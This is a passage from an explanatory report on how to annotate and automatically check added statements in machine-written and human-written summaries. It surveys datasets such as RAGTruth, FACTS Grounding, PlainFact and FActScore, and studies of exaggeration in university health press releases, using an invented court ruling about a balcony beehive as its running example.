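Ding and colleagues also gave language models the same definitions and asked them to label the sentences. All the models missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, mostly labelling them as supported. The tests of LLM judges described earlier did not show whether a judge would accept a true addition that contradicts nothing. These models often accepted such additions, even though the prompt offered a separate label for them. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly draw on knowledge from their training.

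When GPT-5 also received extracts from the web pages that the annotators had saved, its Out-Dependent labels were correct more often, but it did not find a larger share of the Out-Dependent sentences. These conditions were favourable, since the annotators had already found those pages useful. A press office that uses a model to pick out additions for human checking should therefore expect the model to label many of them as supported, and should have someone read a sample of the sentences with that label as well.

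One of the dataset's rules allows a summary to state quoted content as fact if the document clearly identifies the source. That may suit news, but it would be risky for court releases, because a judgment also reports what the parties allege. If the landlord alleges that the bees stung a neighbour, a release saying "the bees stung a neighbour" turns an allegation into a finding. *FaithBench* classes the change from "the Earth was believed flat" to "the Earth was flat" as unwanted, and this stricter rule suits courts better.

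### Marks for true statements in other datasets

Other researchers had already allowed for true additions. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had two annotators mark errors in 600 news summaries by two older models. If Wikipedia confirmed something that the article did not mention, the annotators marked it as "world knowledge" instead of an error. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney's testimonial match, they marked the first name "Wayne" as world knowledge and the opponent, "Manchester City", as an error. Cao and Wang argue that evaluations should treat world knowledge differently from other unsupported content.

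Relying on Wikipedia gives annotators a clear rule, but the rule works only for facts that Wikipedia covers. The beekeeper figure would probably count as an error, because the evidence is in a city register. Agreement was also modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 for the BBC summaries and 0.45 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, even though the two annotators met after every 50 articles (100 summaries) to resolve disagreements.

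*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts added statements as hallucinations even when they may be true, but gives those that may be true a second mark, "implicit_true". Examples are the name of a local officer, or a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. Because the mark is separate from the main label, users who don't want to count these statements as hallucinations can exclude them without relabelling the data. But "may be true" is a weaker standard than a link to evidence, and some of the marked statements are probably false.

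| Task in *RAGTruth* | Marked hallucinations | Possibly true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 2,927 | 846 | 29% |
| Describing a business from data | 9,290 | 907 | 10% |
| Summarising news | 2,072 | 175 | 8% |
| All | 14,289 | 1,928 | 13% |

The 8% for news is far below the four in ten that Ding and colleagues' figures imply. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because *RAGTruth* tested older models and its annotators marked passages of any length instead of whole sentences. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of passages, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. Niu and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed that a passage might be true.

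In FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark for answers based on a supplied document, a true addition gets no label of its own. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompts for LLM judges. The prompt that worked best for two of the three judges sorts sentences into "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" and "no_rad". The last label is for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. The prompt allows the judge to use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", but does not define "trivial".

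The benchmark then reduces the labels to a single verdict. A response passes only if the prompt and document support every claim that needs support, so it fails if it adds one unsupported claim, even if that claim is true. This is reasonable for the benchmark, because its tasks tell the model to use only the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same tasks in the second version and changes only the judge models. A court's press officer is not told to use only the document, but Release A and Release B would both fail under this rule.

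### Two rules for the same answer

Annotators need to know whether they are judging support or truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* puts the difference into two rules for answers to general-knowledge questions. If R is the reference answer and c is a claim in the answer under test, then the answer contains a hallucination

- under the faithfulness rule, if R ⊭ c for at least one c;
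- under the factual-correctness rule, if for at least one c, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is not true.

Suppose the question is about the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". "Lyon" breaks both rules, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. An answer that adds a true detail to "Paris" breaks only the faithfulness rule.

Human annotators labelled 900 answers by the factual-correctness rule and looked up claims that the reference did not settle. The study then had seven LLM judges label the same answers with prompts based on each rule. The annotators found no hallucination in 499 answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of these with the faithfulness prompt and 76 with the factual-correctness prompt, but the number of real hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 wrongly flagged answers to 54,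 so the judges evidently applied the same faithfulness prompt differently.

The study also scored the answers again after removing the added details, much as in the deletion test described earlier for press releases. The rate of wrongly flagged answers fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions caused much of the penalty in this setting. The answers were short and the references even shorter, so the effect on a press release based on a long judgment may be smaller. The study notes that support from the source is often the right target for summaries.

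Two annotators working independently agreed on 271 of 300 answers (Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.81). Agreement was much higher than in the summary datasets, which suggests that people can apply a truth-based rule reliably. However, the annotators made only one yes/no decision about each short answer, which is easier than separating supported statements, true additions and fabrications in a press release.

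The study is unclear about how to label claims that nobody can confirm or refute. Its formula counts a specific claim as a hallucination unless the annotator judges it correct, but its written instructions count it as one only if the annotator finds it false. The judge's remark about "a triumph for nature", which appears in no record, would be a hallucination under the formula but might not be under the instructions. Ding and colleagues would label it Fabricated. Instructions for court releases should say how to label such claims, because they will often occur in quotations and remarks from conversations.

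### Finding doubtful labels

Some labels will be wrong or debatable under any instructions, and checking every label by hand is expensive. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used language models to decide which labels people should check. They started with 1,749 statement-document pairs from 14 datasets, in which human annotators had labelled whether each statement was attributable to its document.

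1. Four language models labelled every pair and explained their decisions. Seo and colleagues kept the pairs where at least one model disagreed with the human label, about 40% of the total.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations. One checked whether the explanation covered every important part of the statement, another whether it led logically to the verdict, and another whether each step was sound. Only pairs that passed all three checks stayed in, which left 344.
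3. Two people examined each of these, at about four minutes per pair.

The annotators found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous pairs and 68 model errors. On the first pass they agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs, which is not surprising, because the method had selected the hard ones.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous pairs by cause. In 20.1%, the annotator had to know something that the document did not contain, for instance that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Another 37.7% were "contextual", a category that includes statements that give a person's full name when the document gives only part of it. Writing "Joe Biden" for "President Biden" would count as contextual, so true additions probably account for more than 20.1% of the ambiguous pairs.

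Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous pairs changed the ranking of systems that check claims. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth of nine. Part of this change may come from the method, which finds a wrong label only where a language model's output differs from it, and so could favour systems that reason like those models. The ranking excluded the four models that had selected the pairs, but most of the remaining systems were also general language models. Seo and colleagues warn against assuming that 16% of the labels in the original datasets are wrong or ambiguous, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data first.

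The method can help with court releases. If an annotator marks a true addition as unsupported and a model marks it as supported, the disagreement flags the sentence. But if the annotator and all the models overlook the addition and mark it as supported, there is no disagreement to flag it. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that models will often make this mistake.

### Writing the instructions

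The first decision is what annotators will label. If they can highlight any stretch of text, two annotators may agree about an error but mark it differently, with one highlighting a wrong date and the other the whole clause. *Mycelium* compared individual annotators with the majority of the others on 154 machine-written texts. The average match was 0.29 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.65 when shared characters counted. Labelling whole sentences avoids this problem, but a sentence with a correct year and a non-existent MP then gets only one label.

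It is better for one person to split a press release into claims before anyone labels it, and to give every annotator the same list. Each claim should make sense by itself. Seo and colleagues had to discard statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" because nobody could tell what "this" was. Their filter for unclear statements removed about 42% of the original examples. Replacing "this" and "he" with the thing or person meant can avoid such losses.

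Instructions also have to deal with common knowledge. The phrase "truly trivial" won't help an annotator decide about green jackets, because their meaning is trivial only to people who follow golf. Annotators can avoid the problem by labelling a fact as a true addition, not as supported, when its only support is their own knowledge. They also tick a separate box if they think most readers know the fact too, so that scorers can choose whether to forgive obvious additions. A short list of legal words and their everyday synonyms, which don't count as additions, would also reduce disagreement.

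Annotators should label an addition as true only if they can provide a link to the evidence, as Ding and colleagues required, along with a saved copy and the passage that confirms the claim. The link lets a second annotator check the evidence without repeating the search. For many additions in court releases, the evidence will be a statute, an earlier order or a hearing list, so accepting only Wikipedia links would make many correct statements look fabricated.

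Some claims need a subject expert. If a release says that an appeal on points of law "never" considers new facts, a lay annotator can easily find a page that seems to confirm it, but a lawyer is more likely to know whether "never" is too strong. Having a lawyer label everything would be expensive, so annotators could have a button that sends a claim to one. They should use it for any statement of what the law is, even if they feel sure of the answer.

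Every release needs a second annotator, who should not see the first one's labels. The project should calculate agreement before the two discuss their differences, because discussion can raise agreement simply by letting the more confident person win. It should also calculate agreement separately for true additions. If each annotator labels 9% of the claims as true additions, they could choose entirely different claims and still agree on 82% of the list. A better measure is

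agreement on a label = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of claims to which both gave the label, and b and c are the numbers to which only the first or only the second did. Suppose that in a list of 200 claims, both annotators mark the same 10 as true additions, and each marks another 8 that the other does not. They agree on 184 of the 200 claims, or 92%, about whether this label applies. But their agreement on true additions is 20/36, or 0.56, so the label needs a better definition or the annotators need more practice.

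The last requirement is a place for unresolved cases. The "questionable" label in *FaithBench* is hard to use because annotators have to guess whether other people would disagree. They can more easily record which labels seem possible and why they are unsure: the claim has two readings, the evidence is missing or conflicting, or the wording is a matter of judgment. A claim with missing evidence can go back to the press office, and annotators then label it a true addition if the office has a reliable record or a fabrication if it doesn't.

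### Six sentences from a release

Suppose the beehive judgment also mentions that the tenant bought the hive in 2021 and signed the lease "on the day of German reunification". A third invented release contains these sentences, each with a single claim:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The regional court had sided with the landlord. | Supported | The judgment reports the earlier ruling. |
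| The tenant bought the hive in 2012. | Contradiction | The judgment gives 2021. |
| The lease dates from 3 October 1990. | True addition | An encyclopedia gives the date of reunification. Annotators tick the box for common knowledge. |
| An appeal on points of law leaves the lower court's findings of fact alone. | True addition | A lawyer confirms it and links to the statute. |
| The landlord is planning to sell the building. | Unresolved | Neither annotator can find a record, so they ask the press office. |
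| The ruling strengthens the rights of tenants across the country. | Unresolved | The annotators choose different labels. |

The third sentence shows why the box for common knowledge is useful. A German annotator might not notice that the judgment never gives the date, while one from another country would have to look it up. The box lets them agree on the label even if they disagree about how well known the date is.

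The last sentence is framing, and it could reasonably get at least three labels. One annotator calls it supported, because the tenant won in a federal court. Another calls it an addition, because the judgment concerns a single balcony and doesn't cover other tenants. A third calls it an opinion, which needs no evidence. Existing schemes don't settle which label is right. The *FACTS Grounding* prompt exempts opinions. *FaithBench* treats the claim that a university has "a diverse student body" as benign when the passage gives only percentages and the number of countries its students come from, but treats calling a pizza "yummy" as unwanted.

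The annotators can narrow the disagreement by splitting the sentence further. The lawyer can judge whether the ruling affects other tenants by checking whether the court stated a general rule or relied on an unusual clause in this lease. Whether the ruling "strengthens" tenants' rights depends partly on what tenants could already do and partly on how large a change must be to count as strengthening. If the annotators still disagree after the lawyer answers, the record should include both labels and the reasons for each.

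## Checking added statements against outside evidence

A checker that identifies which sentences restate the source and which add to it can compare the restatements with the source alone and the additions with other material as well, such as a textbook or an earlier court order. For example, it would check "The tenant may keep the beehive" against the judgment and the sentence about the number of beekeepers against the city's register.

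Many evaluations still compare a summary only with its source text. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), a study of machine-written lay summaries of biomedical research, averages eleven metrics into an overall score, and the three that measure factuality all make this comparison. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) measures factuality with AlignScore and the NLI-based metric SummaC.

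### How PlainQAFact works

*PlainQAFact*, by Zhiwen You and Yue Guo, presents a metric for plain-language summaries of medical research that makes both comparisons. Like QAGS, it generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers elsewhere:

1. The metric splits the summary into sentences. A classifier labels each one as a "source simplification", which restates the abstract, or an "elaborative explanation", which adds to it.
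2. For each explanation, a search model retrieves the most relevant passages from 18 medical textbooks and from StatPearls, a clinical reference with thousands of articles.
3. A language model picks out the important words in the sentence, and a second model writes questions to which these words are the answers. A filter discards any question that the summary itself does not answer.
4. A question-answering model looks for the answers. For a simplification it reads only the abstract, and for an explanation it reads the abstract and the retrieved passages.
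5. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compares each answer with the words from the sentence.

If n_s is the number of simplifications and s_avg their average score, and n_e and e_avg are the same for explanations, then

PlainQAFact = (s_avg × n_s + e_avg × n_e) / (n_s + n_e).

The classifier therefore changes which evidence the metric uses for a sentence, but not how much the sentence counts.

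Suppose a perfect version of the metric scores each sentence in the two invented press releases 0 or 1. Release B has nine sentences about matters in the judgment, one of which gives the wrong year, and one addition, the made-up quotation. It scores (8/9 × 9 + 0 × 1)/10, or 0.8, as it did under source-only scoring. Release A has six supported sentences and four true additions, so its score depends on what the metric can search. With only a legal textbook, the metric can confirm only the definition, so e_avg is 1/4 and Release A scores 0.7, still below Release B. If the metric can also search the earlier court order, the hearing list and the city's register, Release A scores 1.0.

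### The PlainFact summaries

The two researchers built a dataset called PlainFact to train and test the metric. It starts from 200 plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. People who wrote the reviews also wrote the summaries. Four annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences compared the summaries' 2,740 sentences with the reviews' abstracts and labelled 1,213 of them, or 44%, as explanations. They found no related sentence in the abstract for about two thirds of the explanations.

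Only 82 of the explanations were definitions, while 533 gave background and 512 concerned methods or results. A textbook is unlikely to report how a particular review was done or what it found. The full review might include this information, but the metric uses only the abstract.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence was an explanation (Cohen's kappa was 0.43). For example, one abstract calls a breathing disorder the main cause of illness and death in "preterm infants", while the summary refers to babies born before 34 weeks. One annotator labeled this a restatement and the other an addition. A third person chose addition because the abstract never mentions 34 weeks. The classifier, trained on such labels, classified about 77% of held-out sentences correctly. Always answering "simplification" would have been correct for about 56%.

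PlainFact also includes false summaries, which GPT-4o produced by altering every sentence of the originals, for example by changing a number, swapping a name or negating a verb. One altered summary describes the skin patch and the vaginal ring as five methods of birth control instead of two. A good metric should score the 200 originals above the 200 altered versions.

### How much the outside evidence helps

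AUC here measures how reliably a metric scores original summaries above altered ones. The table gives it as a percentage, so random guessing would score about 50. For the middle column, the researchers kept only the sentences the classifier had labelled as explanations.

| Evidence for explanations | AUC, explanations only | AUC, whole summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 72.7 | 94.3 |
| Textbooks and StatPearls | 75.4 | 94.8 |
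| Abstract and textbooks | 78.1 | 95.4 |
| Abstract and StatPearls | 78.3 | 95.9 |
| All three | 81.0 | 96.4 |

Outside evidence raised the AUC for explanations by 8.3 points, but the AUC for whole summaries by only 2.1. More than half of the sentences restate the abstract, so the abstract alone is enough to detect most of the altered summaries. On their own, the medical references were not much better than the abstract. Checking many explanations, such as the sentence about the Booker Prize shortlist, probably requires both the abstract and outside evidence.

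When the researchers skipped the classifier that sorts the sentences and retrieved passages for every one, the AUC for whole summaries fell to 93.2, lower than with no retrieval. The extra passages seem to have interfered with the question-answering model's use of the abstract. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the reported results are identical to those for the abstract alone. Either GPT-4o labelled nearly every sentence as a restatement or the paper repeats a row by mistake.

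Some methods without retrieval did as well or better. QAFactEval, an older question-based metric that reads only the source, also reached 96.4 on whole summaries. On sentences that people had labelled as explanations, it scored 79.3 and PlainQAFact scored 83.3, a difference that narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056). The LLM judge that PlainQAFact beat by 16.3 points on these sentences was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 88.7 on them and 99.2 on whole summaries. However, its scores on the explanations varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.1 for PlainQAFact.

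GPT-4o might have had an advantage because it had written the false sentences. The researchers therefore made false versions of another 200 summaries by replacing medical terms with related ones from a database. GPT-4o still scored 98.4 and PlainQAFact 90.2, so having written the false sentences can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's lead. More likely, its training data covered much of the medicine, whereas it would cover few of the local facts in a court release.

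All these results come from an easier task than the one a press office faces. In PlainFact, a false summary has something altered in every sentence, whereas Release B has eight correct sentences and two wrong ones. Some alterations may not make a sentence false, since the instructions allowed GPT-4o to replace a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The researchers also assumed that every human-written sentence was true, so a metric that caught a Cochrane author's mistake would be marked wrong. The classifier had trained on most of the sentences in PlainFact, although PlainQAFact also did well on summaries from outside that dataset.

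### A poor result on machine-written summaries

PlainQAFact did much worse on FareBio, which contains 175 plain-language summaries that seven language models wrote from 25 full research articles. The researchers regrouped their sentences into 174 factual and 33 non-factual summaries. PlainQAFact's AUC was 66.1, with a 99% confidence interval from 48.8 to 82.1, so it may have done no better than guessing. QuestEval, a question-based metric that uses only the source, scored 86.4, and GPT-4o scored 75.7.

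The researchers put much of the blame on FareBio's labels. Its annotators did not check whether a sentence was true once they had traced it to the source. In a sample of 324 sentences, the metric and the labels disagreed on 109, and the researchers attributed 52 of these disagreements to wrong labels. But all the methods were scored against the same labels, and six of the other seven scored higher than PlainQAFact. The remaining 57 disagreements were the metric's errors, the most common of which was overlooking a number (16 cases). One summary had cut a range of values short, leaving "0.86-0.97 and 0." The metric generated a question about the word "physicians" in that sentence, found the word in the source and missed the error. It could miss the wrong year in Release B in the same way.

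Source length may also have contributed, since the models in PlainQAFact read at most 512 tokens at a time and FareBio's sources are whole articles. The paper doesn't test the effect of length, but anyone adapting the metric to court rulings would need to.

When the researchers tested only added explanations from FareBio, PlainQAFact had the best results, though its lead in AUC was not statistically significant.

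### What medical students marked as false

FareBio's summaries are closer to real use than PlainFact's altered sentences because the models made the errors themselves. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also used summaries written by models. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trial abstracts. Two fifth-year medical students then highlighted whatever the models had added, judged whether it was factual and wrote down their reasons.

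Both students read 75 of the summaries, and their chance-corrected agreement about which sentences contained additions was 0.65. On the 48 additions that both found, their agreement about correctness was 0.86. Deciding what counts as an addition seems to have been harder than deciding whether it was true, although the additions that only one student noticed may also have been harder to judge.

The students accepted GPT-4's explanation that whiplash is "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". They also accepted "wisdom teeth" for "third molars", which Ding and colleagues would treat as knowledge of language rather than an addition. They rejected Llama-2's statement that the drug raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones, because the study had only set out to test whether it could, and was done in rats.

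At least one of the students found a false addition in 8 of Alpaca's summaries, 36 of GPT-4's and 44 of Llama-2's. (The paper's text calls GPT-4's figure, 31.3%, a share of all additions, but it fits only the paper's other description, a share of summaries.) Alpaca made the fewest false additions partly because it explained the least and mostly copied the abstract. All three models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

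A pilot study for *PlainQAFact* used the students' labels to run part of the deletion test described earlier for German press releases. The researchers removed the sentences containing additions from 88 of the summaries whose additions were all true. The scores rose by 6.0% on QAFactEval, 4.9% on AlignScore and 1.9% on SummaC, but fell on two other metrics. Removing false additions from 60 other summaries also raised the scores on the first three metrics. These three metrics therefore tended to penalise additions whether they were true or false. The researchers did not remove supported sentences for comparison, so part of each rise may come from shortening the text.

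### Splitting a text into claims and searching for each one

Other methods skip the sorting step and look for evidence for everything. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then compares each fact with a chosen body of evidence, and the score is the share of facts that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues tested this on biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the evidence. About 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts, like the sentence with the correct year and the non-existent MP.

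Searching for evidence makes a large difference when a language model does the checking. People found support for 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. ChatGPT estimated that 90.1% of the same facts were supported when it had no evidence, and 65.1% when it had passages from Wikipedia.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the evidence does not contradict itself. It also treats missing evidence as a sign of error. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Annotators had counted seven of these as errors after reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page did not mention something that it should have if it were true. One was the claim that a South Korean actor had donated money to charity, which may well be true.

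SAFE, a later method, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites claims so that they make sense alone and drops those it considers irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it drops some claims worth checking and keeps trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE made four overlapping claims from one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, so an error in that sentence could count several times.

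VeriScore, the method that Song and colleagues developed in response, extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify, and leaves out opinions and advice. It would probably ignore the sentence that calls the beehive ruling a milestone. It works like this:

1. A language model extracts the claims from each sentence, using the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "he" and "this".
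2. The method enters each claim into Google as it stands and keeps the titles, short extracts and links of up to ten results.
3. A language model decides whether these results support the claim.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the model. VeriScore's final score is also higher when a text has more supported claims, which suits long answers to open questions better than press releases.

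When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so 94% of the "unsupported" claims in this sample were inconclusive. Someone who sees only that label may think these claims are wrong, so a scorer should keep the contradicted and inconclusive claims separate.

The choice of evidence also affects how many claims are counted as supported or unsupported. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. The counts per answer correlated with those of the original method at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The questions were on general topics, which Wikipedia covers well. The counts would probably differ much more on topics such as a city's beekeepers or a court's hearing dates.

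### How the checks go wrong

If the classifier puts a sentence in the wrong group, the metric searches for the answer in the wrong place. In one PlainFact example, the summary mentions methods that "prevent pregnancy", which the abstract calls "contraceptive effectiveness". The classifier labelled the sentence as an explanation, and the question-answering model answered "cycle control", a phrase from the abstract, when asked what the methods prevent. A sentence labelled as an explanation may really be a restatement if its answer comes from the source document. If the source has no answer for a supposed restatement, the sentence may be an addition and is worth checking again with outside evidence. Better evidence alone won't correct the classification, as GPT-5's results on VeriGray showed.

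Irrelevant passages are easy to spot when they lead to absurd answers. For a sentence describing a contraceptive patch as an adhesive square, the search returned a passage about skin grafts, and the metric extracted the answer "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip". A passage about the right subject in the wrong place is more dangerous because it can produce a high score. Suppose the search finds a report that the number of beekeepers has doubled in a different city. The metric generates the question "What has doubled in ten years?", extracts the answer "the number of beekeepers" and assigns a high score. A person has to check that the evidence concerns the same city and the same ten years.

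Facts can also change after publication. Suppose the press office publishes the correct date for the hearing of the similar appeal, 4 March, and the court then postpones it to 18 March. A checker who opens the hearing list a week later will find a date that doesn't match the release. Evidence newer than the release is a warning sign. The checker should use the version that existed on the day of publication or, for a statute, the version that applied to the case. The court may need to correct its website, but that doesn't mean the writer made a mistake.

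Sometimes the evidence is a copy of the release, which may explain part of the SciNews recovery in the study by Liu and colleagues. If a newspaper reprints Release B, a search for the judge's made-up remark will appear to confirm it. VeriScore is especially prone to this error because it uses the claim itself as the search query, and a copy matches the query almost word for word. A scorer can identify copies by their long identical passages or by a credit to the court's press office. Even after close copies are excluded, a journalist's paraphrase of the quotation may remain. An article should therefore count as evidence only if its writer learned the fact independently of the release, for example by attending the hearing.

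Some facts are not in any textbook, encyclopedia or search index. The date of a hearing, for example, may appear only on a list outside the courtroom or in the court's internal system. A search will typically return plenty about appeals in general but nothing about case 31/25. A scorer should then enter "no evidence found" and ask the press office for the record. Otherwise the release loses marks for the details that local readers would find hardest to get elsewhere.

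### Evidence for a court release

Min and colleagues suggest choosing evidence to suit the text, such as news articles for recent events and scientific papers for scientific findings. For a court release, the best evidence for procedural facts is the docket, the court's official record of filings and dates in a case.

| Added statement (invented) | Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A similar appeal, case 31/25, comes up for hearing on 4 March. | Docket or hearing list | The case number, and the date as it stood on the day of the release |
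| An appeal on points of law leaves the lower court's findings of fact alone. | Procedural statute | Exceptions, with a lawyer's help |
| The landlord had earlier failed to obtain an emergency order. | The order itself, or the docket | The same parties and the same hive |
| The regional court had inspected the balcony. | Lower-court ruling | That the court went there and didn't rely on photographs |
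| The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. | City register | The same area and way of counting in both years |
| "We are relieved," the tenant's lawyer said. | Recording or written statement | The exact words and the speaker |

A lower-court ruling is good evidence only of what that court decided. Suppose the regional court held that the hive breached the lease, and the federal court disagreed. If a release says that the hive breached the lease, the regional court's ruling would seem to support the claim, even though the federal judgment contradicts it. PlainQAFact combines the source with outside passages when it checks an explanation, so it could accept the claim. A checker for court releases should compare every claim with the judgment first, and turn to other documents only if the judgment does not contradict it.

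A court would also need its own classifier. *PlainQAFact* says that fields such as law need one trained on their own texts, and the paper's classifier was trained only on English medical sentences. Someone would have to label a few thousand sentences from German press releases, with clearer rules than the PlainFact annotators had. Until then, people could sort the sentences by hand and use the software only to find documents. A release is short enough for this to be practical, and a reader can also notice when a search has returned the wrong case.

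## Added statements that are true but misleading

A statement can pass every check against outside evidence and still mislead readers about the source document. Suppose the federal court let the tenant keep the beehive because this lease, unlike most, allows any "customary use" of the balcony. A press officer could add any of the following sentences to the release, and a checker would find it true.

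| Added sentence (invented) | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| In the year after the tenant bought the hive, the local hospital treated twice as many people for bee stings. | The court found that the hive caused the stings. |
| Tenants can challenge a ban on balcony hives in court. | The court advises other tenants to do so. |
| More than half of the country's households rent their homes. | The ruling applies to all of them. |
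| The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. | The court relied on this figure. |

The last mistake depends on where the sentence appears. The beekeeper figure is harmless under the heading "Background", but directly after "The lease allows any customary use of the balcony", it looks like the court's evidence that beekeeping is customary. The "benign" label in *FaithBench* doesn't exclude such cases, because readers can welcome a sentence that misleads them.

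### Health press releases and their papers

The best evidence on misleading releases comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper it announced and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

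- **Advice.** The release gives more direct advice than the paper, for instance by telling readers what to do when the paper only addresses doctors.
- **Causal claims.** The study found only a correlation, and the release describes it in stronger terms than the paper. The scale has seven levels, which include "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "might increase cancer risk", "can increase cancer risk" and "increases cancer risk".
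- **Animals to people.** The study used animals, cells or simulations, and the release describes the results as if they came from people, although the paper does not.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The last two columns show how often news stories contained exaggeration when the press release did and when it did not.

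| Kind and period | Releases that exaggerate | News, if the release does | News, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

These percentages cover only subsets of the releases. The 40% for advice, for example, is based on the 213 sets in which the paper, the release or a news story gave any advice.

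The link between releases and news was strong in both periods for causal claims and for animal research, but it disappeared for advice. It is also only a correlation. Some papers may lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, although journalists do rely heavily on releases. Exaggeration about animal research probably fell because many universities had signed an agreement to mention animals in their releases. Some press offices had previously avoided doing so to protect their laboratories.

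Neither study checked whether the stronger claims were true, and some may have been. Alcohol does cause cancer, so "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is true. But a release that presents it as the finding of a correlational study misleads readers about that study.

There is little sign that exaggeration gets press releases more news coverage, though press officers might exaggerate for that reason. In 2011, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for 2014 and 2015 were similar. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found broadly similar results for releases from journals. However, according to Bratton and colleagues, a Dutch study found that releases with exaggeration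 were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

### A trial of more careful wording

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing a press release changes the news. Nine press offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, with "may" or "linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

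News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had set out to correct the release's claims and in 52% when they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. For the main claims in news stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press offices had already written cautious drafts, and some rejected the suggestions. When the researchers ignored the random groups and compared releases by their final wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence when the release's headline did, compared with 32% when it didn't. This larger difference is only a correlation, since offices that write careful releases may differ in other ways. Neither comparison showed that careful wording reduced a release's news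 coverage.

Releases may have become more careful before the trial. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found unsupported causal claims in 28% of releases from the first half of 2014 and 13% from the first half of 2015. The first study by Sumner and colleagues came out between those two periods and attracted wide attention. But the comparison covers only 98 releases, and the rate in 2011 was 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year.

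### How journalists recast papers

Journalists also change a paper's order and emphasis. In *'Don't Get Too Technical with Me'*, Cardenas, Yao and colleagues (2023) built the SciTechNews dataset, which includes 2,431 papers with short news summaries from ACM TechNews, a digest of technology news. The papers' abstracts usually begin with background and end with conclusions. The journalists put conclusions much earlier and gave less prominence to results and, to a lesser extent, methods. They also named more people and organisations, mostly the papers' authors and their universities.

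Most of what the journalists added was harmless. Cardenas and colleagues examined 30 of the journalists' summaries and found 43 details that the source text didn't support, all of which outside evidence confirmed. Typical examples were the full name of an institute that the paper abbreviates, the country it is in, or an author's job title. QuestEval, a metric that compares a summary only with its source, gave the journalists' summaries the lowest score in the comparison, even though human judges preferred them to the machine summaries on every aspect, including factuality.

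Adding that the University of Basel is in Switzerland won't change readers' view of a paper, but moving the conclusion to the top of the summary might, if they stop reading before they learn how small the study was. Checking the summary one statement at a time can't detect this, because the order of the sentences isn't a statement.

### Comparing the strength of two claims

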